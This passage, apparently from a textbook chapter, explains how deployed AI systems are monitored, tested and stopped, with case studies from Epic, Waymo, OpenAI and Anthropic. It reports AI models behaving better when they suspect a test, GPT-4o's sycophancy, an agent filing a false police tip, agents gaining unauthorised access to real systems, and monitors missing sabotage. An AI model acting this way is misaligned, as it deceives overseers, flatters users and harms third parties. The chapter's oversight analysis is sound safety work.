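The same calculation can give the longest delay the company can tolerate. If it can accept 300 extra errors and expects the error rate to rise by three percentage points at worst, or 30 extra errors a day, the alarm must come within 300/30 = 10 days. No alarm based on labels that take 30 days to arrive can meet that limit, however sensitive the test.

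### When the delay is acceptable

Suppose the system decides which customers of an online shop get a $5 discount. Each wrong refusal costs the shop $5 in refunds and perhaps $3 in staff time, so 1,800 errors cost $14,400. If a failure of this size happens once every two years, the shop loses $7,200 a year on average, and it would be wasteful to spend much more than that a year on prevention. Each error costs little, and the shop can reverse it or compensate the customer.

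Now suppose the system decides which emergency patients can go home, and one in every 200 extra errors leads to a death. The same delay would lead to nine deaths. Monitoring alone is not acceptable in this case, even if the alarm works as designed.

Compensation also requires finding the people affected. After 60 days, the shop knows that about 5% of 60,000 decisions were wrong, but it has checked only a small sample. If a new version caused the failure and the shop kept the inputs, it can run them through the old version and check the cases in which the two versions disagree.

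### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs. In 2018, the medical-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts from a sepsis model after COVID-19 patients began to arrive, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first such patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts there and at 23 other hospitals. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% in the three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% in the three weeks after. The number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

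An automatic count of alerts, which requires no labels, would probably have been faster than the nurses. The share had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks, then reached 11% one week after the first case and 15% after two weeks. If Michigan followed the average, an alarm set at 12% would have gone off about a week before its pause.

The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show that the shift was harmful. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The pause could still have been sensible, because staff had limited time to respond and many hospitals' sepsis procedures were designed for bacterial infections.

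The model already had a more serious weakness before the pandemic. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Its AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

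Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that matters less to patients.

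Three years passed between the model's release and this paper. Label delay does not explain the gap, because hospitals know within days or weeks whether a patient had sepsis. Someone had to compare the scores with the outcomes, and hospitals often adopt such tools without making that comparison. A monitor designed to detect change would not have helped, because the model was weak from the start.

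New hospitals adopted the Epic sepsis model even after the findings about it were published. Harris Health in Houston switched on the original version about 18 months later, in December 2022. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 of the 2023 visits to its two emergency departments. Only 7.6% of alerts were followed by sepsis within six hours, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

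Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's setting.

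These results may somewhat overstate how well the alerts performed, because the alerts were live and could prompt clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a sepsis label. However, the rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests the effect was small.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided this problem by studying the second version while it ran silently at three hospitals near Boston. The AUROC was 0.86 when they counted each stay once. When they counted every prediction, it was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The hospitals had not tuned the model, and tuning might have improved the results.

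To reduce the burden of alerts, Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a patient. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones. A hospital should therefore test its silencing rule along with the model.

As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

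### The Waymo school-bus recall

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped for school buses, then drove on while children could still be getting on or off. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its software was designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update changed how the software predicted other vehicles' movements, and it then incorrectly classified some cars as being in the bus's way.

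| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since first known case |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the update widely | About −7 |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first known case | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an early fix | 38 |
| 17 November | All affected cars have the fix | 56 |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to recall the software | 71 |

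Most of the delay here came from interpretation and response. Waymo had a record of the first case, but its engineers identified the behaviour only in October, when they investigated a rise in such events. NHTSA acted on a media report about a car in Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet drove about 16 million miles between the first known case and the completed fix. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

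The school district in Austin, Texas, did its own monitoring with cameras on its buses. It asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo considered its fix sufficient and refused (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Waymo's safety chief said its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Lung and Carlson, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, 2026). If so, replacing robotaxi trips with human-driven trips might not have protected children.

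In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars. A district official quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* said two or three more violations followed. By late January the district had counted 23 violations, and Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that they had continued after the recall.

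At least one later case had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past, according to preliminary findings from the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

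The specification in this case is a simple rule that the car must stay stopped while the bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. The recall fix gave that rule priority over keeping out of the way. But a rule like this protects children only if the car, or the person advising it, recognises the signals.

In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported violations had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. The larger number of violations after the fix is weak evidence that it did nothing, since the period after it was much longer than the period before. To judge the fix, investigators need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus and the cause of each violation.

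Known cases like these probably understate the usual delay, because few systems have their mistakes recorded by a camera on every bus. Price notes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that hospitals have no obvious way to share the ones they do notice.

### Responding to an alarm

The response has four parts: falling back to a safer way of working, diagnosing the cause, rolling back if a new version caused the problem, and retraining if the model is out of date. When harm is continuing, the team should fall back before it has fully diagnosed the cause.

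*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance and suspending the model temporarily if safety is at risk. The team also needs to know what it loses by suspending the model. In the Michigan validation study, the sepsis model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about four a week. At that rate, the hospital lost about four potentially useful warnings in each week of the pause, but its nurses avoided far more false ones.

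To diagnose a failure, the team can start with its own changes, such as new versions, data feeds and thresholds, because their dates are on record and they are often quick to undo. If none coincides with the start of the failure, the team can look for missing or altered inputs, then for a change in the population. It should also check the labels, since a new definition of the outcome can make an unchanged model look worse.

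Waymo wrote a fix instead of rolling back to the old version, which took 18 days from decision to full deployment. The behaviour first appeared with the August update, so rolling back might have ended it sooner, but would also have undone whatever the update had improved.

Retraining is usually the slowest option because it needs good labels and another round of validation. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats it as something to consider after finding the cause, with a named person approving each update and a plan for reversing it.

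### Retraining on data the model has influenced

Even accurate records can mislead a retrained model if the old model affected what happened. Suppose a hospital has two groups of 1,000 patients. Without extra care, 300 patients in group A and 200 in group B would deteriorate. The model correctly flags group A, and extra care prevents half of its cases:

| | Group A | Group B | Total who deteriorate |
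|---|---|---|---|
| No extra care | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Original model sends care to A | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| Retrained model sends care to B | 300 | 100 | 400 |

The records from the second row make group B look riskier, so a model trained on them moves the care to group B, and 50 more patients deteriorate. The next retraining would reverse the decision again.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains that clinicians mistakenly read a retrained model's score as the patient's risk if nobody acts on a score. The retrained model estimates the risk when clinicians are already acting on the old model's score.

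Monitoring can go wrong in the same way. In the example, the original model ranks group A as riskier, but more of group B deteriorates, so the model looks wrong because treatment prompted by its predictions protected group A. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* reports a simulation in which clinicians successfully treated patients flagged by a published hospital model. The model's measured AUROC fell significantly, although the model had not changed. A team that blamed the model for the fall might abandon a useful tool.

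The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly whatever happens, so doctors withhold a treatment that would have helped. The patients do badly, and the model appears accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses when this happens and concludes that a model can harm patients without any drop in its measured performance.

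*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes feedback loops in which a model's decisions reduce the number of cases from one population, which may eventually disappear from the training data.

One remedy is a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom clinicians do not see the score. If the hospital held out 200 patients from group A, about 60 would deteriorate instead of 30. That is a lot of harm for an estimate of the untreated risk that is accurate to within about six percentage points. Hold-out sets are easier to justify when the score's benefit is small or uncertain, as in a silent trial. A hospital can also use records from before the model's release or from a pause in its use, though these may be out of date or come from an unusual period.

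Older records can also help with retraining. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study of feedback loops in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. If concept drift has occurred, however, the older records also contain relations that no longer hold.

### A rule for dividing effort

Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026), in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, match oversight of clinical AI to potential harm. Drafting a patient leaflet needs ordinary professional review, a risk alert needs local validation and human review, and unsupervised diagnosis needs formal evidence and governance. Severity is the right starting point, but the delay calculation shows that volume and label delay matter too. A team can combine them for each possible failure:

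1. Estimate the extra errors before the team could stop the system, using the worst plausible rise in the error rate.
2. Estimate the harm that would remain after corrections and compensation. If the people affected and the operator could bear it, put most of the effort into monitoring and fast rollback.
3. If they could not, repeat the estimate with only the label delay. If the harm is now bearable, work on faster alarms, reviews and rollbacks.
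4. If it is still too great, put most of the effort into prevention. With a usable specification, prove it or enforce it at run time. Without one, use large representative tests, a narrower operating domain or human review of each decision, and do not release the system if these are not enough.

Applied to the main failure of three systems, the rule gives different answers:

| | Shop recommender | Hospital risk score | Automatic brake |
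|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Lost sale | Late treatment, possibly death | Injury or death |
| Reversible | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Volume | Millions a day | Thousands a day | Few emergencies per car, many cars |
| Label delay | Minutes | Days to weeks | Short after a crash |
| Specification | None for a good suggestion | None for sepsis | Yes for braking, none for recognising a pedestrian |
| Main effort | Monitoring | Both | Prevention |

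Suppose a shop's recommender shows a million recommendations a day, and a fault cuts the share that customers click from 5% to 4%. If each click is worth 10 cents, the shop loses $1,000 a day. If an alarm comes within an hour and the shop rolls back the system an hour later, it loses about $83. Extensive work before release would cost far more than it saved. But the shop should not wait for an alarm to catch a failure such as showing knives to children, because a simple rule can block that at run time.

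In the validation study of the hospital risk score, Michigan had about eight stays with sepsis a day. If a fault cut the share of these that the score catches from 60% to 40%, the score would miss 1.6 more cases a day, or 48 in 30 days. About 22% of the septic patients whom the model flagged in the study had not received timely antibiotics. At that rate, about ten of the 48 would lose a warning that might have mattered. With a label delay of only a week, the figure would be two or three.

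The hospital needs a silent trial on its own patients before release, because some of that harm would be irreversible and nobody can write a formula for sepsis. After release, it needs daily alert counts and regular labelled checks. Slow drift is less urgent than a broken feed. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms. A yearly check could catch a decline that slow, but a missing laboratory feed could do more damage overnight.

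Suppose 100,000 cars with automatic brakes each face one emergency a year, about 274 a day in total, and an update raises the share of emergencies in which the brake fails to act from 1% to 3%. That adds about 5.5 failures a day. Even if the maker learned of every failure at once and fixed the whole fleet in ten days, the update would cause about 55 extra failures, some of them fatal.

The maker therefore has to do most of its work before release. As in the earlier braking example, it can prove that the car stops for reported obstacles but has to test the sensors statistically. It also has to bound unnecessary braking, because that can cause a rear-end crash. After release, monitoring can show whether worn tyres or dirty sensors violate the proof's assumptions, so the maker can warn drivers or change the threshold before more emergencies occur.

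## Checking language models and agents

A language model that answers a company's customers can receive any text, so its developers cannot list every input in advance. They also cannot fully specify a good answer, because most questions have many acceptable answers. The same question can get a good answer one hour and a bad one the next, since the model usually picks each word partly at random. The company often rents the model through a supplier's interface, and the supplier can change the system behind it. Some models also work as agents, which use tools to act on files, websites or accounts, and a mistaken payment or message may be impossible to take back.

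### What passing a release test shows

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checked updates to its chatbot, ChatGPT, at the time. Automated tests measured capabilities such as mathematics and coding, and behaviour such as personality. Experienced staff tried the model by hand. Safety tests, which could block a release, mainly covered what a malicious user could get the model to do. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also tested for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and used red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Finally, it ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users.

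If a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 test prompts, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate on prompts of that kind at no more than 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A service that answers 100 million such messages a day could stay within that limit and still give 100,000 harmful answers daily. Real messages may also differ from the test prompts, which testers often choose because they are difficult. Red-teaming does not measure a failure rate, so if it finds no failures, the team learns only that these testers found none in the time they had. In tests for dangerous abilities, a low score counts as a pass, but the score may be low because the testers did not know how to bring out the model's full abilities.

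A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a team has to choose between testing more prompts and repeating the same ones. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time will pass a single test run 99% of the time, but a user who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer. To estimate the overall failure rate with 10,000 runs, a team should use 10,000 different prompts, because it would learn little about the others from repeated runs of one prompt. To find out what a persistent user could extract, it should run 100 dangerous prompts 100 times each.

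Tests that use single prompts can also miss harmful answers that appear only later in a conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argued that such tests and the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model might refuse at first and comply in the tenth exchange, after the user has gradually changed the context. Adding more single prompts to a test would not reveal this.

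### When a model recognises a test

A test result predicts later behaviour only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Upstox, the model reasoned explicitly about whether it was in training or evaluation. When it suspected a test, it generally complied more with safety expectations, an effect Anthropic called moderate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

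Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of the tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate will be

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%

The real rate is more than three times as high. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but leaves it centred on 0.28%, because the test cases are no longer a fair sample of the model's behaviour in use.

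Anthropic did not think this had kept it from learning about important problems in Opus 4.6. It pointed to improvements in its tests, tools for examining the model's internal workings, and the model's behaviour in pilot use. The pilot evidence is the most direct because the tasks are real, but a small pilot, like any early stage of release, can miss rare failures.

A team can also build tests from real work. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had taken actions it should not have, with a new monitoring system switched on. The new system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be low in severity. Tasks copied from real use should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. However, OpenAI chose tasks that had already gone wrong, so the result gives little information about new kinds of failure.

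### Traces, reviewers and model judges

After release, the basic record of a model's work is the trace, which contains the user's messages, any reasoning the model writes down, each tool call and its result, and the final answer. If an agent books the wrong flight, the trace can show whether the agent misread the request, received an outdated timetable or typed the wrong date. The trace should also record which model version and server handled each request, so engineers can match complaints to recent changes.

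People can read only a small share of these traces. If reviewers read 300 random conversations out of 100,000 a day, they have a 26% chance of seeing a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000. User reports cover far more conversations and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But users report only what they notice and dislike, so a flattering answer or a plausible falsehood may go unreported.

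Many developers therefore use a second language model as a judge. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common for one model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. A judge can read every trace, but its error rate depends on the cases. In an AISI study reported in Thanh Niên's *Các bài kiểm tra an toàn AI Agent có thể tạo ra*, a monitoring model missed 0.2% to 0.5% of successful sabotage in basic tests and 22.7% in harder ones.

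A team can correct for the judge's mistakes by having people check a random sample of the conversations it flagged and another of those it did not. Here is an example for one day:

| Judge's verdict | Conversations | Checked by people | Found to be bad | Estimated bad conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 1,800 |
| Not flagged | 97,000 | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 1,940 |
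| Total | 100,000 | 1,200 | 140 | 3,740 |

The judge flagged 3% of conversations, and the corrected estimate of the share that are bad is 3.7%. These figures are fairly close only because the judge makes two kinds of mistake that partly cancel out. It is wrong in 40% of its flags, and it misses more than half of the bad conversations. A team that checked only flagged conversations would find the false alarms but not the bad conversations the judge missed.

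Like the prediction-powered correction described earlier, the estimate is right on average however poor the judge is. But the true share of bad conversations could plausibly be from 3% to 5%, mainly because the estimate for the 97,000 unflagged conversations depends on just 20 cases. The calculation also depends on reviewers agreeing on what counts as a bad answer.

Oversight of this kind may also become less effective. AISI reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

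### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| 25 April | The release is complete |
| 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and, late that night, changes the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
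| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed account |

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

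None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impression and the measurements, and it released the update.

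A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. The A/B test OpenAI ran judged the new version partly by users' ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to get good ratings, so more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The expert testers' judgement was useful because it did not depend on those ratings.

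OpenAI responded quickly compared with the earlier cases. It made the first correction about three days after the release began and completed the rollback after about five. Changing the instructions reduced the harm while engineers prepared the rollback. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 10,000 of them acted on bad advice in those few days, that would be 50,000 people.

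After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It said behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, could now block a release even when A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain updates early.

### Three faults at Anthropic

The GPT-4o update changed the model itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software and servers that run the Claude models. Each fault affected only some requests.

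| Fault | Began in 2025 | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | Fix released from 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
| Wrong server settings | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25–26 August | The most likely next word sometimes dropped | Rolled back for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

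The first fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic began releasing a fix. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users got one poor answer after another while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people who used the coding agent Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

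The third fault was in the compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip. To save time, Anthropic's code used an approximate method for finding the most likely next words, and the fault sometimes made this method give completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until August, when engineers removed it because they believed a separate repair had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

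Anthropic had standard safeguards, including benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and release to a small group first. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the results were noisy. If a healthy model fails 10% of prompts, chance alone can move the number of failures in a 500-prompt test from 50 to anywhere between about 37 and 63. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, only four of the 500 are affected, so the test could not detect the fault even if all four failed. In the worst hour, 80 would be affected. If a quarter of those failed as a result, the 20 or so extra failures would be noticeable, but only if the test ran on the live servers during that hour.

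Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. The reports rose sharply on 29 August, and engineers did not immediately connect the rise with that day's routine change. Privacy rules protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce, because they limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

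Anthropic then developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also added a pre-release check for unexpected characters. Such a check, like the Mayo Clinic's count of troponin tests, needs no labels or judge. To address the privacy problem, Anthropic planned tools to let engineers investigate users' feedback without exposing more of the users' conversations.

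### When the supplier changes the model

Either type of failure can affect a company that builds on someone else's model, even if the company has changed nothing. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year without changing the model's name. It did not actively announce the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

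Some suppliers let customers stay on a dated version of a model. This protects them from deliberate updates but not from server faults. The effect of a fault can depend on which service the customer uses to reach the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, both far below the level on Anthropic's own platform. A company that tests a model through one service should therefore repeat the test if it switches to another.

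The customer can keep a few hundred prompts from its own work, with agreed standards for a good answer, and run them every day through the same interface its product uses. To detect a small decline, it has to combine results over many days or watch for specific symptoms, such as replies in the wrong language or code that does not run.

### Tests that reach real websites

Testers can learn how an agent behaves only by letting it act, so a test can itself do harm. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several of these cases. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, written as if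 by someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description.

The model's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not cover submitting forms. Anthropic interpreted the transcript as showing the model producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. A list of forbidden actions omits whatever the people who wrote it forgot. If a simple component outside the model had allowed only listed actions, it would have blocked the form submission unless someone had decided to permit it.

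The model sent the tip on 18 July, and the police say Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later. The transcript contained the evidence from the first day, so there was no label delay. The police department had treated the tip as spam and never passed it to its crime centre, but called the delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Faults in the test setup contributed to other cases. An unreleased model submitted a real government form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it. In another test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

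More serious cases had come to light that summer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The company discovered this by reviewing old transcripts. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The safety of the test depended on the environment being isolated, and an automatic check of the connection before each run could have shown that it was not.

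OpenAI had a similar delay. On 18 June 2026, one of its agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal while looking for figures on medicine spending. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the government after another 30 days, on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*.

Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. In tests on the reported cases, its new measures blocked every one. This test is necessary but gives only weak evidence about future cases, because the company already knew which actions it had to block. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar policy of training its most advanced models without live internet access and requiring a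 safety review before each wider stage of use.

Isolation makes a test safer but less realistic. Anthropic notes that public benchmarks for web search run on the live internet by default, and it has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. An agent that works well on saved copies of web pages may fail on a live site that changes or returns an error, and a model may more easily recognise an artificial environment as a test. A team can start with saved pages, then let the agent read live pages without submitting anything. Finally, the team can allow the agent to act, at first only on sites whose owners have agreed.

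### Stopping an agent in time

Even when monitoring raises an alarm quickly, the response can be slow. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside service that its network restrictions should have blocked. According to OpenAI's timings, reported by Mediafax, the monitoring system raised an alarm after about 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. OpenAI revised its procedures for intervening.

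In November, it announced a system for stopping jobs faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each research job gets an identification number, and any job that runs an agent needs an approved safety case, which the next section explains.
2. Whenever the job asks a model for output, the server that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
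3. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends its number to Control Room, which then refuses all its further requests.

The servers store recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. The check is in the servers because each researcher's code changes often and could leave it out. If Control Room fails, the servers refuse all requests, which interrupts research but prevents agents from running unsupervised. The system covers OpenAI's research jobs, and the company's customer services have separate controls.

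The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the job. In the September case, Control Room could not have shortened the 15 minutes before the alarm or the time people needed to decide. An agent that acts every five seconds takes about seven more actions in 35 seconds, 180 in 15 minutes and 1,800 in two and a half hours. Even 35 seconds is too long if one action can do irreversible harm.

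For such actions, the check has to come before the action takes effect, as in runtime assurance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

This type of check needs a very low false alarm rate, because an agent may take hundreds of actions in one task. If a classifier wrongly blocks one action in 1,000, and each block ends the task, about 63% of tasks with 1,000 actions will end early. To keep that share below 5%, the classifier can wrongly block only about one action in 20,000.

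A team can reduce the problem by applying the strictest checks only to irreversible actions. An agent that prepares invoices, for example, can read files freely, and a reviewer can look at a sample of its traces later. It can write drafts under a monitor that can halt it, since a person can delete a bad draft. Before it sends a payment, a simple component checks the recipient and the amount, and a person approves anything unusual. If the agent takes 1,000 actions for every payment, the person gets few enough requests to read each one properly.

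## Making the case for release and meeting legal duties

Someone has to decide whether the tests, proofs, run-time limits and monitors together justify releasing a system. In several industries, engineers write that reasoning down as a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses the common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

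### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence for it, an argument for why the evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions on which the argument depends. For example, the claim might be that an automatic brake fails to stop for fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000. The evidence might be a proof that the car stops for anything its sensor reports at 50 m or more, and a test in which the sensor reported 3,000 pedestrians in a row at that distance. The argument is that the car can hit someone only if the sensor reports late or the braking fails. The proof rules out braking failure, and the 3/n rule limits late reports to 0.1%. The assumptions include a dry road and test pedestrians who resemble those the car will meet.

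The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for supporting the claim "this AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack" directly with evidence. A low score on a hacking test supports this claim only alongside an argument that the testers brought out the model's full abilities.

"Acceptably safe" also needs a definition. UK safety regulation uses the principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. The operator keeps reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

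### A worked case for a hospital risk score

Suppose a hospital wants to use a score that predicts which patients on its adult wards will deteriorate within a day. Nurses will make an extra check on every patient the score flags. The hospital claims that patients will be at least as safe with the score as without it, and it has three pieces of evidence:

1. In a silent trial, the score flagged 270 of the 400 patients who deteriorated, or 67.5%. With 95% confidence, it catches at least 64%.
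2. It raised 25 alerts a day, and the nurses have time for 40 extra checks.
3. In a rehearsal, staff switched the score off and the wards carried on with their routine checks.

The argument for release is that the score only adds checks, so some patients may get help sooner, while those it misses still get routine care.

Writing this down exposes an assumption that a silent trial cannot test. Once nurses can see the score, they may check unflagged patients less carefully. The third of deteriorating patients whom the score misses would then be worse off than before. The hospital therefore has to monitor the routine checks as well as the model:

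| Assumption | Monitor | Alarm level | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses still check unflagged patients | Weekly share of routine checks done on time | Five points below the level before release | Suspend alerts on that ward and find the cause |
| Test results and vital signs reach the score | Hourly share of missing inputs | Above 5% | Hide the scores and call the IT team |
| Patients resemble those in the trial | Monthly mix of ages, wards and admission types | Any group's share moves by ten points | Check outcomes separately for that group |
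| The score still catches enough patients | Outcomes of the latest 50 patients who deteriorated | 27 or fewer caught | Suspend the score and review the missed cases |
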